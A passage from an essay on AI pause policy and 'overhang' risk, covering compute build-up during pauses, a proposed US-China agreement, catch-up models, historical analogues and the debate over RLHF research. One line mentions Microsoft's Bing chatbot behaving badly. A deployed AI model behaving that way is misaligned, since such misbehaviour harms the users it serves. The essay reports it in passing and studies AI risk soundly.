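This keeps chips from standing idle, but it doesn't remove the overhang. Chips that serve customers can also train models, and under the 70–25–5 split most of them would be available for training as soon as the rule ended. Labs at full speed in Gan's model use 50% of their computing power for that research, so going back to 50% from 5% would give it ten times as much without any new chips. Revenue from customers also pays for more chips. Supporters of a pause argued in 2023 that investment would dry up. The AI Futures Project's rule would help to prevent that, and a pause that companies can afford is easier to keep in place.

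The project worries less about computing power building up during a purely American slowdown, because it expects one to be short. It puts the US lead over China at roughly four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. An international agreement could last for years or decades, and the project warns that it could leave "dry tinder", a stock of unused computing power that would fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

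Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants a milder slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a more specific form of the transfer premise, in which a weak version becomes worth studying only after it passes a certain level of capability.

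In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Waiting to use a new model restricts that model's work but leaves the chips free for other research, so it need not build up unused computing power. Even if all research stopped, computing power that doubles every six months would grow by only about 5% in 14 days, and by 26 to 41% in 60 to 90 days.

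Waits this short produce almost no overhang, but they also buy very little time, which is why Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US seeks a deal with China, because making the risk very small would take many years. Under this proposal, if the talks failed, companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China. A slow restart would limit the damage from an overhang, but China's progress would determine how slow it could be.

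Amodei's demands about chips concern China. The September essay calls for keeping export controls, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now supports three bills on chips. Limits on what China can buy would not stop computing power from accumulating in American labs.

### If a long agreement collapses

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. The US and China would ban a rapid takeoff driven by better software, but computing power would keep growing and AI would improve mainly through larger systems. Forethought calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes a takeoff about five times faster. If the plan collapsed in 2033, a takeoff would therefore be 25 times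 faster, so one that would have lasted a year would last two weeks. If the plan collapsed in 2040, the same takeoff would be about 600 times faster and last less than a day.

These speeds depend heavily on how well extra chips substitute for time. Under Gan's square-root rule, the same increases make research only 10 and 100 times faster, so the year shrinks to about five weeks or four days. Shulman and Sandberg's argument about software implies that experiments that have to run one after another would slow research further. But even five weeks would leave very little time to study each new system.

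Forethought argues that the importance of the computing power that accumulates during a pause depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal to pause. If an ordinary takeoff was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly make things worse, and the years of delay would be worth having. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a fast takeoff and kept the risk of extinction near 10%, a failed deal could lead to a fast takeoff and raise that risk.

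To prevent this, under Plan A the United States and China would each threaten to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running.

Forethought doubts that the threat of retaliation would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the takeoff could be over or the cheater could have copied its models elsewhere. A country that retaliated would also expect to lose its own data centres in return. That fear discourages a first strike with nuclear weapons, but here it would discourage the strike that is supposed to enforce the deal. The retaliating country would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and by 2040 these might make up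 most of the economy.

### A rival's catch-up time

Growing computing power can undermine an agreement even while both sides obey it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because there is less to absorb as the gap closes.

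In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*. It also absorbs a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, catching up takes

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months.

If both countries pause, the gap stays the same but chips accumulate, so a follower that later decides to cheat can do research faster. On Gan's usual assumptions about computing power, *a* doubles every year. Absorption does not speed up, so *T* falls by less than half each year. Under the simple formula, *T* falls from 12 months to about 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.6 and 5.7.

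An inspection system that works at the beginning can therefore fail later. At the start, if inspectors take ten months to find a secret programme, the leader still has time to restart before the follower overtakes it. After a year of compliance, the same ten-month delay is too long. The countries need faster detection as the agreement ages, which costs more.

Gan asks how long both sides would be willing to pay. In the example, they will fund inspections that take 18 months on average to find a secret programme, but not faster ones. Inspections this slow can still deter cheating, because even a modest chance of being caught can make cheating not worth the risk.

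| Months of compliance | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Longest average detection time that still deters (months) | Will both pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if computing power doubles every three months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the 18.9-month period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost means that no agreement can begin. A verified commitment to equal safety research extends the period to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable to both sides. Plan A's full pause in frontier development, from 2035 to 2040, would have to last 60 months.

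Gan had no evidence for how much the two governments value survival and control, so the dates are only illustrations. Deterrence here also means only that cheating doesn't benefit a country on average. At the weakest level of inspection that deters, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss, although in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader and the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. The more general result needs only growing computing power and a follower that does some research of its own. Under those conditions, catch-up time falls while the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

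### Limiting chips as well as training

A freeze on chips would stop the follower's computing power from growing, so the catch-up time Gan describes would stay the same for as long as both sides complied. A freeze would also weaken the catch-up premise, since chip factories take years to build and a country can't make up for five lost years of construction in a few months. In this respect, Sandberg's suggestion of slowing Moore's law looks better as a condition of a pause than it did as a separate policy.

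Forethought leans towards a version of this for the early years of a deal, though it is unsure which route is safer. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. One advantage is that they could allow more chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route. A government that started by building chips would have to persuade people to destroy very expensive data centres to change course. However, larger systems may be easier to oversee because they can reach a given ability while still reasoning in words that people can read, whereas smaller systems might need to reason in a form that people can't follow. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

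A chip freeze leaves existing chips and algorithms in place, and the chips could still be moved from serving customers back to research. Under Plan A, companies may also investigate new algorithms if they publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a cheater could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. In that case, the chip freeze would have replaced a hardware overhang with an algorithmic one.

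Limiting the spread of methods may matter more than limiting chips. When Gan halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, to represent hardware restrictions, the follower takes 1.3 months longer to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's methods adds 2.9 months. These are different kinds of intervention, and the model leaves out what each would cost, but the comparison suggests that secrecy could help as much as chip controls for a country that wants to be able to pause. Secrecy conflicts with Plan A, which makes frontier research public so that each side can check what the other is doing.

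To prevent an algorithmic overhang altogether, governments would have to restrict research into better methods. But they would also want safety research to continue, since that is much of the reason for pausing, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two.

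## What happened to other technologies after a ban or interruption

No government has paused frontier AI and then lifted the pause, so nobody knows how far labs would catch up afterwards. Wars and laws have interrupted other technologies, and their later progress offers some evidence. In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for a technology that had surged after an outside interruption ended, and found no good example.

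Heninger examined several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, most of which show record performance on some measure over time. Heninger looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. A graph with that shape counted as an overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs explained the growth afterwards. Heninger left "progress" and "input" vague to catch as many candidates as possible. Heninger also considered technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

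### Land speed records

Only one case combined an outside interruption with faster growth afterwards. In August 1939, John Cobb drove a car at 368 mph. The Second World War then halted record attempts. Cobb reached 394 mph in 1947, but the record hardly moved again until August 1963, when Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a jet-powered car. By November 1965 he had reached 601 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* gives the rate of increase as 1.8 mph a year before the surge and 164 mph a year during it.

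The explanation fits the overhang argument well. A fast car needs a powerful engine, and engines kept improving while record-breaking stopped. Armed forces paid to develop jet engines and at first kept them for their own aircraft. According to Heninger, private buyers had little access to them until after 1958. By the early 1960s they were cheap. Smithsonian magazine's *The Bonneville Jet Wars* describes how Breedlove bought a fighter engine for $500 and a rival, Art Arfons, bought a more advanced one for $600. Record-breakers bought so few jet engines that a halt in their sport could not have slowed the engines' development.

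The surge still fell short of the old trend. Between 1922 and 1939 the record rose by about 14 mph a year, and at that pace it would have reached about 730 mph by late 1965. Jet cars closed just over half the gap in two years, then progress slowed again. The record reached only 622 mph in 1970 and 763 mph in 1997.

The war also explains less of the pause than it seems to, since 16 of the 24 years came after Cobb's 1947 run. In *Race to 400mph*, Frankel points to the difficulty of putting power through a car's wheels on a slippery salt lake. The best American site had only about 12 usable miles, so drivers had little room to build up speed. A jet pushes the car without needing grip from the wheels. Wheel-driven cars have improved little since, and their record in 2001 was only 458 mph. Until 1964 the official rules also required record cars to be wheel-driven, though Breedlove ignored them.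 Part of the pause was therefore due to an old design reaching its limits, and jet cars would probably have produced a jump in the record even without the war.

Heninger suggests that if more money had been at stake, someone might have built a jet car earlier and made progress smoother. That is plausible for a hobby, but more money would probably do little to smooth progress under a legal ban, which stops rich developers as well as poor ones.

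### Cables, accelerators, alcohol and reactors

The graph for optical cables looks most like the standard picture of an overhang. Their capacity, measured as bandwidth times distance, stalled and then climbed quickly back to trend, although nobody had restricted their development. Moving from one generation of cable to the next usually took one major change, but moving from the third to the fourth took three changes that worked only in combination. The fourth generation came late and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators followed a similar pattern, with each design yielding smaller and smaller gains until a new one replaced it.

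Heninger excludes both cases because the delays came from the technologies themselves, so they can't show what happens when a legal restraint ends. They are more relevant to Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, in which missing ideas delay AI. The history of optical cables suggests that progress can jump once several missing pieces are available.

Prohibition is closer to an AI ban, because the United States outlawed alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933. Manufacturing improved greatly in those years and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American producers could have returned with much lower costs. Heninger found no usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sharp fall in cost.

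This is a weak test because the expected effect is small. According to figures that Heninger cites, the price of alcohol for drinking at home rose by 44% between 2000 and 2023, while prices in general rose by 79%, so alcohol became cheaper in real terms by just under 1% a year. If progress was similar in the 1920s, 13 missed years would amount to a price cut of about 12%. Even a complete catch-up would be hard to detect in consumption figures from the bottom of the Great Depression.

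American nuclear reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If the old trend had continued to the present, reactors would cost about a millionth of what they do now, and even the advocates don't predict a drop close to that size. Heninger concedes that the trend, which rests on only four years of data, would probably not have lasted so long. The rules are still in force, so nobody has observed what would happen without them.

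One reader replied that nuclear power is an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that the industry has mostly not built. The reader expected that if regulators eased the rules, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then speed up for a time. That faster growth would be a partial catch-up and would come after years of warning.

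### Why catch-up might be rare

Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples, and calls them speculative. One is that restraints tend to last. The coalition that won a temporary ban is usually still there when the ban comes up for renewal, while the banned industry has less money to fight it. When a ban ends, stricter rules often replace it, as they did after the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of American nuclear power, where rules kept tightening and no plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023.

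Heninger also cites a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that American states decided by narrow referendum votes. About 40% of them were still in force a century later, which is a high share for policies that barely passed, but the other 60% had ended within a few decades. At that rate, an AI pause that had to last for decades would probably end too early.

Another explanation is that a ban drives away money and people. Young technologies often lose money and depend on investors' optimism, which a ban reduces. Heninger expects investors to return fairly quickly, but students who chose other careers and researchers who changed fields would take longer to replace. The last explanation, which supporters of an AI pause gave in 2023, is that demand for the input falls.

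### Navies and nuclear tests

Readers of the survey proposed warships as a counterexample. Between 1922 and 1936 the main naval powers limited their battleships by treaty, while aircraft and the techniques for flying them from ships kept improving. The United States then built warships so quickly during the Second World War that, by one set of figures, its total tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

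Heninger found something like an overhang in the tonnage data for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval-history blogger then persuaded Heninger that the figures were unreliable, with some off by a factor of ten. Tonnage also depends mostly on how much a country decides to spend, and a war with Japan would have led to a huge building programme with or without the treaties.

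A moratorium on nuclear tests, which the survey does not cover, is a stronger candidate. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They stopped for political reasons, including public fear of radioactive fallout. Military leaders on both sides pressed to resume testing, and the Soviet Union did on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed two weeks later. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, by the Arms Control Association, gives the number of tests worldwide.

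| Year | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. Preparation during the moratorium seems to have made this possible. Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts thought the Soviet Union must have prepared for at least a year to test at such a pace.

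The number of tests measures activity rather than progress, and the Berlin crisis might have led to more testing even without a moratorium. The naval example has a similar problem, because the events that ended the restraint also gave governments a reason to hurry. But this makes both cases more relevant to an AI treaty, because rival powers that abandon a treaty after losing trust in each other will probably also spend heavily to get ahead.

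### A burst without a return to trend

The nuclear tests would only partly meet Heninger's standard. The world carried out 252 tests from 1959 to 1962, about three quarters of the number expected at the average pace of 1957 and 1958. That average is inflated by an unusually high count in 1958, when all three powers fitted in extra tests just before the moratorium. Testing did not fully catch up, but the pace in 1962 was more than twice the 1957–1958 average.

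The speed premise concerns the pace of progress, so a burst of progress can be dangerous even if the technology never returns to its old trend. During the jet-car surge, the land speed record rose about 12 times as fast as it had between the wars, but it still ended well below trend. Conversely, a technology that pauses for five years and then advances at twice its old speed for five more returns fully to trend, but people may have no great trouble adjusting to it.

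It is harder to judge whether the burst of nuclear tests did lasting harm. Burr and Montford write that the renewed testing added to the tension over Berlin. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis and Nuclear Testing*, by the test-ban organisation CTBTO, testing reached an all-time high in the months before the missile crisis of October 1962, and both superpowers kept testing during it. Fear caused by the crisis then helped revive negotiations, and in 1963 the three powers agreed to stop all except underground tests.

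### Too few lifted bans

Nobody had interrupted most of the technologies in the several hundred graphs. Only a restraint that came from outside and later ended can test the catch-up premise, and the survey and its readers found only a handful. Even five such cases without a burst would be weak evidence that bursts are rare, because if bursts followed 45% of lifted restraints, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in five cases.

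Databases of costs and records also over-represent technologies that people kept making and measuring. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) finds a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. These cases support Heninger's view that restraints often last. But they can't show how fast a technology would advance if its restraint ended, so history gives us more reason to think a sudden end is unlikely than to think it would be harmless.

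More examples might turn up where a legal monopoly ends. One reader suggested looking at important patents, since a cheaper input could quickly and greatly increase output of the final product. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013), a report on computing for particle physics, has a possible example. It charts, over three decades, how much long-distance network capacity physicists could buy for $1 million, and finds a "major discontinuity" when Europe deregulated its telephone monopolies. Network technology had presumably improved faster than the monopolies cut their prices. However, the chart covers purchases for only a few experiments, and it measures the capacity customers could afford rather than technical progress.

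### Is AI a different case?

A commenter on the AI Impacts survey questions whether most of these technologies resemble AI. Many technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, which a ban stops. AI progress may instead be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. If so, land speed racing deserves more weight than one graph among several hundred, because racers also depended on an input that other people were paying to improve. The comparison is imperfect, since AI companies account for much of the demand for their chips.

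*Against Argument from Overhang Risk* treats the shortage of AI chips as strong evidence against the idea that a pause would remove nearly all the obstacles to superhuman AI and so cause a sharp jump. A reader drew the opposite conclusion, because if labs are short of chips now, a pause that lets chips accumulate would remove that constraint. The reader is right about the direction of the effect, but a jump in computing power need not bring an equal jump in ability, as other obstacles may appear once chips are plentiful.

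More recent work has modelled catch-up with equations, which does not answer the historical question. In Gan's model of a single lab, computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the lab does, so the build-up premise is true by assumption. The model's six-month doubling time for computing power is based on the growth of training runs since the early 2010s, when no pause was in force. In Gan's model of two rival countries, doubling the takeoff to 36 months barely changes how long the follower takes to catch up after a two-year joint pause, but that check also leaves the growth of computing power unchanged.

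## Unused ability in existing AI models and methods

Chips can build up during a pause, and so can unused ability in trained models (a capability overhang) and unused methods (an algorithmic overhang). OpenAI measured unused ability by comparing its customers. Researchers can also measure it by changing how they use a model.

### Getting more out of a trained model

A language model often gets an arithmetic problem wrong if it has to answer at once, even if it can do each step correctly. When prompted to write out its reasoning first, it can use each written step to work out the next, and it gets more answers right. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, doesn't change the model. Researchers can also get better results by giving a model tools such as a calculator, generating many answers and picking the best, or fine-tuning the model, which means training it briefly on examples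 of the behaviour they want.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it needs *C*′ to reach that score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

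For example, Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the same amount of text. Training compute is then proportional to the number of parameters, so the larger version took about nine times as much (540/62). On a set of maths word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller model's score by more than switching to the larger model did, so the technique's compute-equivalent gain was at least about nine. It needed no extra training, but generating answers with it took up to ten times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

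| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
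| Generating 100 answers and picking the best | Over 26 on one maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These estimates are rough, since Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other people's experiments. They are also narrow, because a larger training run tends to improve many abilities at once, while a calculator helps only with sums. But later work supports the general finding. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that cheap improvements after the main training run can raise ability significantly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate for early reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering. By that estimate, this training raised scores on science and maths tests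 about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

A cap on large training runs would stop almost none of this work, since fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers could keep improving existing models during a pause, which would gradually use up some of the capability overhang. But they could also apply the same techniques to the first larger model they trained afterwards. Some techniques work better on larger models, as chain-of-thought prompting usually does, so part of their benefit would arrive only after the pause.

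### Modern chess programs on old computers

Better methods can get much more out of the same hardware, as chess shows. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated that a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. A more careful rerun, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, moved the date to 1997. Home-computer programs reached that level in about 2006, so people had the necessary hardware at home about nine years before they had the software.

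Later chess programs need even less computing power. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) describes a test in which Stockfish 17.1 played slightly above Kasparov's level while examining about 100 positions a second, two million times fewer than Deep Blue. That ratio exaggerates the saving in computing power, because Stockfish does more work on each position. Stockfish also uses a neural network too large for the memory of the slowest old machines.

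Hippke tested the reverse case in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became only about eight times faster over those years, so Hippke credits better algorithms with 50–70% of the improvement. The 2022 study *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* gives hardware a larger role, attributing 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go and several other fields to computing power.

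Despite this large overhang, computer chess did not improve suddenly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. Programmers found improvements one at a time and used them immediately, so progress was fairly smooth even though the hardware could have supported much better play.

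The experiments show that old computers could have run better programs, but not that anyone could have written those programs at the time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in 2021 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Stockfish's developers test code changes by having versions of the program play thousands of quick games against each other, which would have taken far longer on 1997 hardware. Faster computers may therefore have helped people find methods that slower computers could have used.

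### How much AI progress depends on scale

Researchers usually measure progress in AI methods by how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of the same ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better methods for pretraining (the main training run, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text) cut this amount about threefold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold. Combined with improvements made after pretraining, these trends advance the best models as if training compute alone were growing more than thirtyfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that all improvements in methods and data together cut the computing power needed tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

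Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured much slower progress in small experiments. They trained small models using combinations of the publicly known training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year.

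The difference greatly affects estimates of an algorithmic overhang. If methods kept improving at Epoch AI's rate during a three-year pause, training would become 1,000 times as efficient, compared with about four times at Patel and Han's rate. The 2023 critic's example of a three-year pause assumed a 64-fold gain from methods. Patel and Han's rate is lower partly because they left out reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. They also think many methods matter most at large scale, since much research has gone into stopping very large training runs from breaking down.

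Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated this dependence on scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models and found a combined gain of less than 10-fold. Adding estimates for other improvements still left the total below 100-fold. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

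The new method's advantage can grow with scale if error falls faster under it than under the old method. Suppose a model's error is proportional to *C*^(−*a*) under the old method and *C*^(−*b*) under the new one, where *C* is training compute. To match the new method, the old one needs training compute proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a*), so the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1). If *a* and *b* are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is 1.4 times *a*, every tenfold increase in training compute makes the gain about 2.5 times as large.

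When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Both changes matter more at larger scales, so much of what looks like steady progress in methods may come from using the same few ideas with more computing power each year. A cap that held training runs at one size would stop that part of progress immediately, even if researchers kept having ideas.

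However, this conclusion extrapolates from small models across about five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI thinks it needs testing at larger scales. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain if the gains came from better data. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, so it isn't clear how much a cap would slow progress from better data.

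### Finding new methods under a cap

An overhang can still build up when new methods work only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough training compute to use them. If researchers could still discover those algorithms while a pause capped training compute, the algorithms would accumulate unused and all begin to work when the cap ended. Developers would then benefit from the stored methods and the stored chips at the same time. A pause prevents this only if researchers also need large experiments to find the methods.

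Gundlach and colleagues argue that researchers often need large models to see whether an improvement works, because one that matters greatly at large scale may look modest in a small test. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many improvements look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Epoch AI also says that training on human feedback and training for long reasoning would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019. People could have had both ideas while using small models, but they needed large ones to see that the ideas worked.

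Barnett (2025) gives evidence on the other side in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which lists 36 improvements that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing power each improvement took to develop. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight modern AI chips, or under a limit on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2. A pause on the largest training runs would be much looser than either limit.

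The Transformer's inventors used only one machine with eight graphics chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to develop it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the early Transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2023 training budgets. If someone invented a similar design during a pause, developers could test it on a small system and get most of its benefit after the cap ended.

Barnett counts only the experiments in the papers that introduced each improvement. This leaves out failures and later tests on larger models, but researchers under a cap would probably find ways to experiment with less computing power. The computing power used for the counted experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median experiment in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ operations, which a cap at the 2025 level would permit because the largest training runs of 2025 used 10 to 100 times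 more.

Economists also ask whether, when AI automates AI research, more research work can make up for scarce computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that it easily can in the baseline economic model, but hardly at all in a model where researchers need ever larger experiments to match the frontier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed.

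A cap on large training runs would most likely lead to a partial build-up of unused ability. Researchers could keep inventing methods and trying them on smaller models, but they couldn't find out which ones work at the largest scale. When the cap ended, they would have many promising ideas but would need time to discard the ones that fail.

### The dispute over training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the main example in a dispute over whether safety researchers should leave such ability unused. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers that the second model scores highly. Critics argued that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer.

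Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that researchers needed to build simple solutions before they could study harder problems, and that other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang. People would underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they saw their mistake. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous level, so a rush at the end would shorten the most valuable period. Christiano thought these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay.

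Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that nobody can close a capability overhang without discovering new capabilities. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew about for years before it spread, and argued that this delay slowed AI considerably. Christiano disagreed, saying the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to use it. Evidence that larger models usually gain more from the technique supports his explanation but doesn't rule out that the delay had some effect.

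Conjecture also argued that early gains compound, so a small advance now could bring a catastrophe much closer. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that this does not follow from exponential growth. If ability doubles every year, a 10% improvement brings every later level forward by log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, whether the improvement comes early or late.

Conjecture's claim does hold if better AI speeds up AI research strongly enough. Suppose the percentage growth rate of ability rises in proportion to its current level. The time left before ability grows without limit is then inversely proportional to that level, so a 10% improvement cuts the time left by about 9%. The same improvement therefore shortens the time left by more if it comes early, by 11 months when ten years are left but only one month when one year is left. Conjecture did not offer such a model itself.

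Christiano replied in the discussion that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building chips, training researchers and developing products would still take time. The world would lose a year with AI at today's level but get back half a year with AI at more dangerous levels. These effects cancel out if a later year is worth twice as much for safety as a year now. More generally, if a fraction *r* of the lost time comes back, a later year must be worth 1/*r* times as much for the effects to cancel out.

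A commenter from AI Impacts found some evidence against Christiano's assumption. In preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of later progress. If that is right, later progress would not slow down to make up for any of the lost time. The commenter warned that the dataset was small and the statistics were not rigorous, and still thought Christiano was probably right.

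Christiano did not favor faster progress in general, and estimated that it had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. Conjecture put the change at about GPT-2. They disagreed more about the size of the harm. Christiano guessed that the capability gains from safety projects did 1–10% as much harm as the projects did good. This assumed that researchers who choose projects for safety speed up AI a tenth as much as they would if they were trying to. If safety work instead speeds up AI as much as ordinary AI research does, the estimated harm is ten times larger.

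People also disagreed about the commercial effect of RLHF. A critic argued that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had an effect equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He estimated that if $10 billion was 2–5% of total investment, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. He guessed that working on RLHF and early language models had an effect of a few days.

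### What later progress suggests

Reinforcement learning has become much more important since 2023, and Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to it. This fits Christiano's prediction that RLHF would matter more over time, but it also means early work on such methods may have had larger commercial effects than it seemed to in 2023. The critic's evidence from that year was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

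The later slowdown that Christiano expected is not visible, and Epoch AI thinks progress in methods may even have sped up in recent years. This does not refute Christiano, because progress might have been faster still if people had discovered later what language models could do. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without RLHF, so the half-year estimate remains a guess.

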